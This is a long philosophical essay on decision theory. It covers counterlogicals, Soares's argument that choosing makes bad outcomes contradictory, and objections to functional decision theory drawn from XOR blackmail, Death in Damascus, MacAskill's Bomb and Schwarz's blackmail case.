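Demski and Garrabrant list counterlogicals among the open problems of decision theory. They found no method that reliably gives an agent reasonable expectations about actions it won't take. Conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing by zero, proof search produces spurious proofs, and both added uncertainty and forced exploration give wrong answers in some cases. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant had reached a similar conclusion about agents that learn their mathematical beliefs. Such an agent can keep taking the $5 because it never observes the result of an action it doesn't take.

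Demski and Garrabrant also consider whether the problem is an illusion. Someone outside the five-and-ten problem can solve it by putting different agents into the same universe and comparing their winnings. The agent can't do this, because nothing it observes divides the universe into an "agent" and a remainder that is a function of what the agent does. So there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. Demski and Garrabrant reply that people do manage to take the $10, so they must be doing something that nobody yet understands.

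Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. Kocurek, writing about five years later, concludes that counterlogicals are a solvable problem even for agents that know their own algorithm. He points to several existing accounts, including Nolan's impossible worlds and causal graphs extended to mathematical facts. He also argues that probabilities given an impossible supposition can still add up, because the laws of probability can hold in the theorist's language even if words like "not" behave oddly in the agent's. He doesn't settle which account is best, and he doubts that any single ordering of worlds or any single graph will suit every case. He suggests, among other things, that artificial agents could learn by trial which of them gives the best results. Such an agent would still need some way to learn about the actions it never takes.

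Others have tried to avoid Löb's theorem itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three assumptions shared by standard logics of knowledge and belief: that an agent believes whatever it can prove, that it draws the consequences of its beliefs, and that it believes that it has those beliefs. Combined with self-referring sentences, these assumptions make the standard logics inconsistent, and the paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency. These may be the right way to model a human-like believer, but they don't help a program that searches for proofs in PA, because provability in PA meets all three conditions.

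A third line of work replaces proof with prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs are likely to output, including programs that consult the same oracle. With such a device, an agent can have accurate beliefs about a world that contains other agents like itself. But accurate beliefs about what an agent will do caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, and they do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

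## The 2017 argument that choosing makes bad outcomes contradictory

If an agent that follows the chicken rule found a proof that it won't take some action, it would take that action, so a sound proof system contains no such proof. Nate Soares argued that all good decision-making works by ruling things out in this way. His argument appears in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited email exchange from April 2017 with an unnamed correspondent. They were discussing an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020.

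The correspondent, who was defending mainstream game theory, suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent. If they can't arise, it hardly matters what CDT would recommend in them. Soares agreed that such problems contain contradictions, but he thought a good agent uses those contradictions to its advantage.

### A hundred dollars and a cosmic ray

In Soares's simplest example, which has no predictor, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it normally would. If it learns that this has happened, it has to visit a hospital, which costs $1,000. The agent also knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray hits it.

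An EDT agent treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck, and taking the $1 as evidence that none has. It expects to end up $900 worse off if it takes the $100, so it takes the $1 except on the rare occasions when a ray makes it do otherwise. Its belief that it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes is therefore true.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on whether a ray has hit it, and that $100 is more than $1. It takes the $100 even when no ray has hit it, so the statement that it takes the $100 only when hit is false. The same goes for an FDT agent. Soares concludes that one can control an EDT agent by telling it facts about itself, but anyone who tries this on a CDT agent will have told it something false.

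The opposite description would fit an EDT agent just as well. Suppose the agent believes that it takes the *$1* if and only if a ray hits it. Taking the $1 would then mean losing $999 overall, while taking the $100 would mean keeping all of it, so the agent takes the $100 and again its belief is true. Both descriptions are self-fulfilling, and EDT gives the agent no way to reject the worse one. Soares and Fallenstein used a similar case in 2015, in which an agent almost never takes the best action. If it did, it would conclude that cosmic rays had damaged it and pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

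Soares describes the CDT agent as making a bad universe impossible, and considers this a feature of a decision theory rather than a fault. But when the agent takes the $100, the description of the agent turns out to be wrong, and nothing contradictory happens. The agent only compares $100 with $1, and isn't trying to prove the description wrong. The example shows that an agent who chooses well will falsify some descriptions of itself as choosing badly, but it doesn't yet show that falsifying a description can be a *reason* to choose something.

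### What an algorithm rules out

Soares then makes a much more general claim, that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions." Suppose a program models the outcome of each available action and returns the action with the best outcome. Someone who knows the code and the models can derive which action it returns, so supposing that it returns a worse one contradicts the code. According to Soares, this is the whole reason for writing such a program. Similarly, a programmer writes tax software so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is the way that completes the tax return.

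This seems right as an account of programs, though a less dramatic way to put it is that the code determines the output. It also applies to problems without predictors, because on Soares's view every action a deterministic agent doesn't take is inconsistent with a full enough description of the world.

The step from tax software to XOR blackmail, however, depends on a predictor. The software's code is enough by itself to make a wrong output impossible. An agent who refuses to pay in XOR blackmail is supposed to make an observation impossible, namely the arrival of the letter at a house without termites, and the agent's code can do that only if a predictor responds to what that code would do.

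### Four worlds, two of them consistent

Soares works through XOR blackmail by listing four worlds. The letter either arrives or doesn't, and the house either has termites or doesn't. The predictor sends the letter if and only if there are no termites and the agent would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. Once we fix what the agent would do on receiving the letter, two of the four worlds become contradictory. With a 1% chance of termites, $1,000,000 of damage and a demand for $1,000, the results are:

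| World | Agent who would pay | Agent who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Contradictory | 1% chance, loses $1,000,000 |
| No letter, termites | 1% chance, loses $1,000,000 | Contradictory |
| Letter, no termites | 99% chance, loses $1,000 | Contradictory |
| No letter, no termites | Contradictory | 99% chance, loses nothing |

Not getting a letter can also be contradictory, because the predictor always sends one when the condition holds. For example, if the agent would refuse and has termites, she must get a letter.

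The expected losses are then:

$$\text{pay: } 0.01\times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99\times \$1{,}000 = \$10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.01\times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99\times \$0 = \$10{,}000$$

The agent's policy determines which pair of worlds is consistent, but it doesn't affect the 1% chance of termites. Paying changes only when the letter arrives. Soares asks whether she would pay $1,000 to make sure that the letter comes only when the house is sound.

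The FDT formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a slightly different sum because it subtracts the $1,000 from a payer's outcome whether or not there are termites. The expected loss from paying is then $11,000. But an agent who would pay never receives the letter when she has termites, so she doesn't pay in that case. The extra $10 is the expected cost of a payment that she could make only in a contradictory world. Refusing is still better, but even people who know the problem well can easily include such a world in their calculations.

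In the 2015 version by Soares and Fallenstein, the average losses from paying and refusing differ much more. The agent is a program that trades on the stock market, and there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read its code demands $100 million on the same terms as in the letter. A program that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. Under EDT, the program still pays once it has the message, because losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million.

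The table also shows why making the worst world contradictory isn't enough. If an agent is disposed to pay when she gets the letter, the world with both a letter and termites is contradictory, but she is still just as likely to have termites, only without a letter. She may even be slightly worse off, because an agent who refuses to pay gets a free and accurate warning whenever her building has termites, as Yudkowsky points out in *Termite dilemma*.

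### Are these problems inconsistent?

The correspondent first raised the objection that such problems contradict themselves when discussing Death in Damascus. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will go to the city he predicted. His predictions are never wrong. She values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1.

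A CDT agent who is sure that she will stay in Damascus expects Death to be there and would rather flee, but if she is sure that she will flee, she would rather stay. The correspondent pointed out that game theorists normally assume that rational players have correct expectations and choose the best response to them. A CDT agent can't do both here if Death is certain to find her, so the problem violates these assumptions.

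Soares replied that the phrase "best response" assumes CDT's counterfactuals. An FDT agent reasons that Death would be in Aleppo if she fled there, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1. She correctly expects to die in Damascus, and staying is the best response to that expectation under her own counterfactuals. The problem is therefore consistent for her, but not for a CDT agent with settled and correct beliefs about her own choice.

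The correspondent still felt that a CDT agent ought to notice that she can't escape. Soares agreed that she knows this, but under the CDT formula she evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of her choice. In a variant due to Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free, and someone offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of living, and otherwise she is certain to die. Under CDT, buying the coin is worth $499 and the better of staying and fleeing is worth at least $500, so she turns the coin down. Soares's view is that an agent can't avoid reasoning about impossible situations, and that it matters whether it imagines the right ones.

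When the correspondent raised the same worry about XOR blackmail, Soares answered that the problem still works if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. He is right about 99%. If the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, an EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because she puts the chance of termites at 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. At 51%, the chances are 1.04% and 0.96%. The difference in expected damage is about $790, less than the $1,000 demanded, so she would pay only if termites cost more than around $1.3 million.

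This answers the objection that the *problem* depends on a contradiction. But the explanation in terms of contradictions fails once the predictor can err, because all four worlds are then possible for every agent. The agent should still refuse, but refusing no longer makes anything inconsistent.

Soares returned to this gap in *Notes on Can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He says he has sketched a proof that anyone who disagrees with FDT and its relatives must disagree with them about perfect predictors. The proof splits a problem into the case where the predictor reasons correctly and the case where it doesn't. The rival theories agree about how to combine the two cases and about what to do in the second, so they can only disagree about the first. For example, a predictor that is right 97.5% of the time can be treated as one that reasons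 correctly 95% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Carlsmith doubted that every imperfect predictor can be divided up like this, and Soares conceded that some can't. Where the division works, the strict contradiction also arises in problems with imperfect predictors, in the case where the predictor reasons correctly.

### What changes when the letter arrives?

The correspondent's next objection concerned someone who already has the letter. If she pays, she must be in a world without termites, since otherwise there would be a contradiction. So never paying seems to be the best strategy at the outset, but paying seems best for someone who is going to receive a letter.

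Soares denied the second half of this. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so an agent who pays is "basically just burning $1000," whatever she has learned. Even with the letter in her hand, she should compare the two columns of the table as a whole and refuse, rather than ask which act is best given that she has received the letter.

He then suggested that the agent could instead think of herself as not yet knowing whether her universe is contradictory. If she is holding the letter in a house without termites, her refusal makes that world inconsistent, and the scenario will never have existed.

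A CDT agent also refuses to pay, because paying won't remove any termites and refusing saves her $1,000 whether or not the house is infested. She can reach this decision without ignoring the letter or taking a view on contradictory worlds. XOR blackmail is therefore a good argument against EDT but a poor test of whether an agent should force contradictions.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make a similar case against EDT without an unusual predictor. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

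John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he faces torture. If he does pay, the lights in the two rounds must be either red and then a rigged red, or green and then red. In the first case the chance of torture stays at 90%, because the rigged light gives him no evidence. In the second it is 50%, because the green and red cancel out. Since he can't tell which case he is in, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although the coin has already landed and paying only makes his evidence less informative. The argument relies on a disputed view about how to form beliefs when one doesn't know which round it is, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge. If they are right, the mistake of paying for good news doesn't depend on perfect prediction.

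Soares and Fallenstein had already described a problem that can test Soares's idea, because forcing the contradiction in it looks costly to the agent who does it. A researcher has a virus that will crash the market, costing both him and a trading program at least $150 million. Once he deploys it, only a $100 million payment from the program within a day can stop it. He can predict the program perfectly, and he deploys the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

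A CDT program would pay if it found the virus deployed, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million, so the researcher deploys it. A program that would refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing. The world in which the researcher has deployed the virus and the program refuses is therefore contradictory. But if we consider only that world, refusing costs the program an extra $50 million, and the reason that was enough to support refusing in XOR blackmail now favours paying.

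### Why should the person who is already there care?

The correspondent's last objection is about this kind of case. He granted that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand. But if you care about your own life from now on, and not about other instances of your algorithm, shouldn't you do what is best for you given what you learn about your situation, as CDT recommends?

Soares answered that anyone who can should commit now to acting like an FDT agent in every problem that begins in the future. A CDT agent should agree, because committing now can influence future predictors. He said he had made this commitment himself, along with stronger ones about problems that began in his past.

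A CDT agent rejects these stronger commitments, and Soares used another version of the virus to argue that this is a mistake. The program can rewrite itself, but only after the researcher has obtained its original code and before he decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows this and takes it into account. Rewriting itself now can't affect the copy the researcher already has, so CDT gives the program no reason to commit to refusing, and it ends up paying $100 million. Soares admits that no such argument would persuade a true CDT agent. He is addressing people who haven't settled on a decision theory and who may find the result hard to accept.

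He also thinks people can act on such commitments. Someone who sees two full boxes in transparent Newcomb may find the extra $1,000 too tempting to leave, but Soares doesn't think this counts against the theory any more than weakness of will counts against a moral theory. He says he could simply take one box, and compares this to keeping a New Year's resolution. If he breaks his diet today, his future selves, who reason as he does, will presumably break it too.

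This is a good argument for *having* the disposition, but the correspondent had already granted that and was asking why someone should act on it once they know where they are. Schwarz makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. FDT says not to pay, because people who don't pay are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

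Schwarz stipulates that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but can err, so an agent who would refuse to pay may still be blackmailed and ruined. If the blackmailer is infallible, no agent who would refuse is ever blackmailed, and Soares can claim more than that the disposition to refuse was a good one to have.

Carlsmith gave a version of the objection that applies even then. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, he imagines the traveller from Parfit's hitchhiker standing at a cash machine in town. The traveller reasons that if he doesn't pay, the driver must have been wrong about him, since he can see that he is alive and in town. And if the driver was wrong, he loses nothing by not paying. Soares replied that this treats the driver's accuracy as something the traveller can control. Soares instead holds the driver's accuracy fixed and gives up the observation that the traveller is in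 town, because if the driver reasoned correctly, a traveller who wouldn't pay is in the desert.

### "It always would've worked"

The exchange centres on what Soares says about an infallible predictor. He accepts that nobody is ever in a contradictory situation in the real world. But a predictor working out what an agent will do doesn't yet know which situations are contradictory, and so has to consider the agent in some that may turn out to be. What she would do in those situations determines how the predictor treats her in reality.

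In XOR blackmail, this happens as follows when the house is sound:

1. The predictor finds that there are no termites.
2. He considers what the agent would do if she received the letter.
3. He sees that she would refuse, which would make the letter false.
4. He has promised to send only true letters, so he doesn't send it.

The agent has refused only in a situation that the predictor considered at step 2. No real person has held a false letter and caused it never to have come. Soares sums this up by saying that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked", and he adds that this is sufficient. It never works because the occasion never really arises, and it always would have worked because the predictor doesn't send that letter to an agent disposed to force the contradiction.

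The slogan doesn't specify what the agent gets instead. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares illustrates this with a deliberately silly problem: you are offered a cookie or a bonk on the head, told that you are going to choose the bonk, and asked which you choose. Taking the cookie would refute the problem, so it is odd to assume that you would then get a cookie. The problem also needs to specify what happens to people who refute it. You should take the cookie if they get two cookies, but accept the bonk if they die alone in the desert.

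Parfit's hitchhiker has this form. The traveller at the cash machine can pay $10,000 or nothing, and the story implies that he will pay. If he would contradict this by not paying, he would have been left in the desert, so he should pay. In the virus problem, refusing contradicts the story, and an agent that would refuse never faces the virus, so it should refuse. Leong's *Conditional Consistency* (2020) gives a name to problems like these, which are consistent only if the agent makes certain choices.

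A more exact version of the slogan is therefore that an agent benefits from being disposed to force a contradiction when the rules specify what happens to agents with that disposition, and that outcome is better. This also refutes the argument for paying in XOR blackmail. Paying rules out a letter that comes with termites, but under the rules an agent who would pay can still have termites and simply gets no letter.

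Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, compared the reasoning to backward induction. In the centipede game, Peter takes the money at the start because of what Mary would do later if he didn't, even though taking it means she never gets the chance. Similarly, the predictor decides whether to send the letter by considering what the agent would do in a world that her refusal rules out.

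The comparison is a good reply to the objection that reasoning about situations that can't arise is illegitimate, since ordinary game theory relies on such reasoning. It gives less support to forcing the contradiction. In backward induction, each player does what is best for her at the point she is assumed to have reached. By this standard, refusing is right in XOR blackmail, because it saves $1,000 whichever situation the agent is in. But in the virus problem, a player who found the virus deployed would lose less by paying, so backward induction implies that the program pays and the researcher deploys the virus.

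### The premise that carries the weight

Set out in steps, the argument for forcing the contradiction is this:

1. Before acting, a perfect predictor works out what the agent would do in a certain bad situation, without first knowing whether the situation is consistent.
2. The forecast matches what the agent would do there.
3. If the agent would force the contradiction, the predictor acts so that the situation never arises.
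4. What happens instead is better for the agent.
5. The best policy therefore includes forcing the contradiction in that situation.
6. In any situation, an agent should do what the best policy says to do there.
7. So an agent who finds itself in the bad situation should force the contradiction.

The first three premises come from the rules of the problem. The fourth depends on the payoffs. It holds for the virus but not for an agent who pays in XOR blackmail to rule out the letter that comes with termites. The fifth step follows from comparing agents with different policies, as in the tables. An agent who is a fixed program needs counterlogicals to make that comparison about itself, but somebody choosing which program to build doesn't.

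The argument depends mainly on premise 6. The correspondent accepted that FDT was best beforehand, so he could have accepted everything up to step 5. But he denied that someone who has received news should go on acting as though they were still choosing a policy.

Soares's suggestion that the agent is not yet sure whether her universe is contradictory offers some support for premise 6. The suggestion is quite natural in XOR blackmail, because the letter doesn't reveal whether there are termites. If the agent refuses, it is still consistent that the letter is true and she has termites. The virus case leaves no consistent possibility, because a program that sees the virus deployed, knows that it will refuse and is certain that the researcher never errs has inconsistent beliefs.

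The program might conclude that it exists only in the researcher's forecast, in which case refusing costs it nothing and saves the real program $100 million. Or it might conclude that the researcher can make mistakes after all, in which case refusing loses another $50 million. Uncertainty about which is true may well justify refusing, but it does so by giving the program a reason to care about the effects of its choice elsewhere. This doesn't establish premise 6, which applies even to an agent without this uncertainty.

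*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) explains the disagreement in the same way. Critics of FDT judge the decision in the situation the agent is in, which the post calls a "branch", while defenders judge the policy across all branches. On this view, the word "rational" doesn't settle which is correct. The post also argues that predictors who make conditional predictions are in effect players in a game, since their responses depend on what the agent would do if they acted differently.

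Its example is the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who would reject a very unequal split tends to get better offers. If a greedy offer comes anyway, rejecting it costs her whatever she was offered, and she may reasonably wonder why she should pay for a policy that has just failed. Soares's argument is strongest where this can't happen. Against a perfect predictor, an agent who would refuse a demand never receives it, so no real person ever has to refuse at a loss.

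## When the agent sees that the bad situation is real, 2018 to 2026

If a predictor can err, it will sometimes send a demand to an agent who refuses to pay, and she will suffer for refusing. She knows that her situation isn't contradictory, because she is in it. The best-known objections to FDT concern agents like her.

### A dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz's blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory* is of this kind, because the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can err. Paying $1 would save the victim from ruin, and she is certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing can't deter anybody. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

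In January 2019 a reader replied to Schwarz that, by Soares's argument about contradictions, the case would be logically impossible for an FDT agent if the blackmailer never erred. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors in all his cases to be fallible, so nothing in them was impossible. The reader also argued that if the predictors are fallible, the cases where FDT does worse are rarer than the cases where it does better. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he didn't think this was the right test. He preferred to compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

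Whether an FDT agent pays depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer predicts correctly 99% of the time, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. Someone who would refuse gets the demand 1% of the time and loses $1,000 on average. Someone who would pay gets it 99% of the time and loses 99 cents on average, so an FDT agent pays. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right more than about 99.999% of the time. A commenter made the general point to Schwarz in 2022, and he agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. He answered that FDT still recommends refusing at some level of reliability, and that his example needs only this.

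Schwarz also points out that an agent can get the benefits of refusing without following FDT. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, so refusing is the better outcome for her once the demand arrives. A blackmailer who predicts well therefore leaves her alone too.

### A bomb in an open box

The philosopher William MacAskill presented a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his problem, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that he would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person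 in the universe, and nobody will ever predict him again.

Under FDT, the agent takes Left, because if his procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, the box would almost certainly have been empty, and he would have saved $100. Under both CDT and EDT, he takes Right.

Judged beforehand, the case for Left is overwhelming. Let *V* be the amount in dollars at which the agent values avoiding the bomb. Being disposed to take Left costs him 10⁻²⁴ × *V* on average, and being disposed to take Right costs him almost exactly $100. Paying is therefore the better policy only if

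$$10^{-24}\times V > \$100,\quad\text{that is,}\quad V > \$10^{26}.$$

An agent who values avoiding the bomb at $10 billion should pay at most a hundred-trillionth of a dollar in advance to remove the risk.

The critics accept this arithmetic but think it is irrelevant once the agent sees the bomb. The figure of 10⁻²⁴ was the chance that an agent disposed to take Left would find a bomb there, and this agent has found one. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should take the act that is best for him. Here one act costs the agent $100 and the other kills him, so he has no uncertain outcomes to average. MacAskill thinks a similar principle would hold for near certainty, which would answer the objection that a careful reasoner is never certain of a fact about the world.

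This example depends heavily on the stipulated error rate. Suppose that, before looking, the agent thought there was one chance in a million that the story about the predictor was false and the predictor had merely tossed a coin. If he knows that he would take Left, a bomb there would be very strong evidence for the coin toss. Judged in advance, being disposed to take Left would also carry about one chance in two million of burning to death, so paying to take Right would be the better policy for anyone who values avoiding the bomb at more than about $200 million. A real person could therefore take Right because of such doubts, even on the reasoning that supports FDT, but the dispute concerns an agent who has none.

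### What an error does to the 2017 argument

Soares's correspondent had asked to see XOR blackmail worked out from the beginning, with a stated chance of termites, to check that a change of strategy leaves that chance alone. The exchange that MIRI published gives no such calculation for a predictor that can err. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor is right about 99% of agents, regardless of what they would do and whether they have termites. This is what happens to 10,000 agents of each kind:

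| World | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | 1, loses $1,001,000 | 99, lose $1,000,000 |
| No letter, termites | 99, lose $1,000,000 | 1, loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | 9,801, lose $1,000 | 99, lose nothing |
| No letter, no termites | 99, lose nothing | 9,801, lose nothing |

Each column contains 100 agents with termites, so the policy does not affect how many agents have them. The average loss is still lower for those who would refuse ($10,000) than for those who would pay (about $10,980).

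Refusing is still cheaper, but no longer because of a contradiction. Of the 198 refusers who hold a letter, half have termites. The other 99 have a letter and a sound house, which is the situation that refusing was meant to rule out. About 1% of all refusers are in that situation.

Refusing makes the letter rarer. Among agents with sound houses, 99% of those who would pay receive it, compared with 1% of those who would refuse. Soares allowed for something like this when he wrote that the purpose of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible "(or at least very unlikely)". A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggested the weaker slogan that decisions are for making bad outcomes unlikely. But a bad outcome that is merely unlikely still happens to somebody, and a decision theory has to cover that person's choice.

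The advice is easy to accept in XOR blackmail because the 99 agents keep their $1,000 and have no termites. An error leads to a larger loss in the virus problem. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, a trading program that would pay loses $99 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $1.5 million. Refusing is the better policy as long as he errs less than 40% of the time. But if the virus has been deployed, a program that refuses loses $50 million more than it would have by paying.

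These averages change smoothly as the error rate falls, but the contradiction appears only when the rate is exactly zero. So the contradiction can't justify refusing when the predictor is 99% accurate, and whatever does justify it applies equally at 100%. The only difference with a perfect predictor is that no real agent ever suffers the bad outcome. Anyone who recommends Left in Bomb has to defend the policy on its own merits, including what it requires of the agent for whom it fails.

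### Judging agents by the whole set-up

Abram Demski offered such a defence in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He proposed that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction, and should judge agents by how they do over the whole construction.

In Bomb, this means starting before the simulation. If we send in agents who would take Left, about one in 10²⁴ meets a bomb, and the rest save $100. If we send in agents who would take Right, nearly all pay $100. Demski compares the agent who burns to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational because he knows how the dice fell.

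If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take Left can never face the bomb, and Demski counts this in the agent's favour. He also uses the point against Guaranteed Payoffs. Any description of Bomb must either give the predictor an error rate, which brings in uncertainty from before the agent looked, or make her perfect, which makes it impossible for an agent who sees a bomb to take Left. If there were no predictor, and one box simply killed the agent while the other cost $100, an FDT agent would take the second box like everyone else.

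MacAskill objected to judging choices by an agent's prior beliefs. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found I prefer hummus. If my choice is judged by my prior, he argued, I should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what one learns, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "take avocado" even by my prior. Choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act after learning the facts give the same result here, because nobody reacts to what I would have chosen if my tastes had been different. In Bomb, the predictor does react to what the agent would choose on seeing the bomb.

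Demski's requirement is sensible and shows how strange the agent's position is. But MacAskill can describe the construction in full and still ask what the unlucky agent should do. The comparison with the gambler doesn't help much, because the agent in front of the bomb hasn't chosen yet, while the gambler placed his bet before the dice fell and can't take it back.

A commenter who worked at MIRI gave a closer comparison, a bet that the loser can still back out of. A predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If you win, it pays you $2, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on losing. If you lose, you may either pay $1 or back out. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average, while someone who would back out gains nothing. By Guaranteed Payoffs, a loser should back out, since he knows for certain how the coin landed. Anyone who follows the principle therefore can't profit from bets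 like this.

Losing is common here, so a critic can't say that the policy pays off only by gambling on a very unlikely event. The critic can still say that once the coin has landed, the loser has no reason to hand over a dollar. The example shows the disadvantage of being disposed to follow Guaranteed Payoffs, but MacAskill's principle is about acts.

### What did the simulation see?

Bomb also doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left, which affects what FDT recommends. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* asked about this.

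If the simulation saw an empty box, the predictor's forecast depends only on what the agent does when he sees no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb. A UDT agent who sees the bomb concludes that the predictor made one of her rare errors and pays the $100, as MacAskill thinks he should. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent's response to seeing a bomb determines whether there is one, and the best policy is to take Left. The two readings differ in the same way as the two versions of transparent Newcomb.

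The defence of pragmatic FDT published in 2026 asks the same question about the note:

1. The predictor wants to know what the agent will do, and the agent will have read the note.
2. An accurate simulation must therefore read the same note.
3. She has to write the note before she knows how the simulation will choose.
4. If she then leaves that note for the real agent whatever the simulation does, its wording can't carry any information about whether there is a bomb.

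The note is informative only if the predictor makes a conditional prediction. She could predict what the agent would do if he saw the note, then leave both the note and the bomb if he would take Right, and neither if he would take Left. An agent who would take Left then sees the note only if she has made a mistake.

This analysis doesn't save the agent, who can see the bomb in the open box and doesn't need the note. But it does show that Bomb supports MacAskill's objection only if the predictor tested the agent's response to the bad situation itself. The same 2026 defence compares this version to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. He usually leaves companies that would refuse alone, but occasionally he misjudges one and it loses everything. Described this way, the loss looks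 like an ordinary drawback of a policy of not paying criminals.

Part of the shock may also come from the size of the stakes. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique noted that most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, being disposed to take Left costs $10 on average, while paying $100 to avoid the fine whenever there is one costs $99. An agent who finds the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Taking Left wastes $900, which is much less horrifying than burning to death, but the critics' objection applies equally.

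If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent may be the simulation. One commenter argued that the agent should take Left for this reason. An agent disposed to take Left sees a bomb every time the predictor simulates him but almost never in reality, so if he sees one, he is almost certainly the simulation. The same commenter thought the agent should take Right if the predictor used no simulation.

The first commenter replied that a selfish agent should take Right. If the agent is a simulation, the simulation will end as soon as he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, Left will burn him. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another participant pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening his eyes. The first commenter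 agreed, but did not know how to answer someone who had made no such commitment and now saw the bomb.

In 2020 a reader had put a broader form of this reply to Schwarz, quoting a LessWrong argument that the victim in his blackmail case might be merely hypothetical, and that her decision whether to pay determines whether she is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), rules out the uncertainty by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that he is real. The stipulation seems fair, at least if one can predict people without creating conscious copies of them, and it leaves the defender of Left with the argument from policy.

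### Keeping a commitment

Another defence from 2026 gives up the claim that taking Left is rational. On this view, decision theory covers which choices are rational, and a separate subject covers what people should bind their future selves to do. If a blackmailer predicts his victims before he threatens them, everyone agrees that it helps to have bound oneself not to pay. Nobody can foresee every such case, so the proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment and then sees the bomb takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. People do something similar, though milder, when they get out of bed early because they told themselves to the night before.

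This makes the same recommendations as FDT to people who have made the commitment, without the part of FDT that critics find hardest to accept. It gives a person who never committed herself no such reason to choose Left, whereas FDT recommends Left to her too.

Timing is also a difficulty, as it was when Soares defended commitments about problems already under way. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, and if she ran her simulation before the agent made his commitment, it came too late to affect her prediction. The answer in the 2026 defence is that hardly anyone has been predicting people in enough detail for this to matter. That is probably true of ordinary life, but it doesn't help the agent in Bomb.

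### A leg for a life already saved

In Bomb and the blackmail cases, the policy fails only when the predictor errs. Bentham's Bulldog describes a case where the policy harms the agent even though the predictor was right. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He wakes you if he predicts that you will, and otherwise leaves you asleep.

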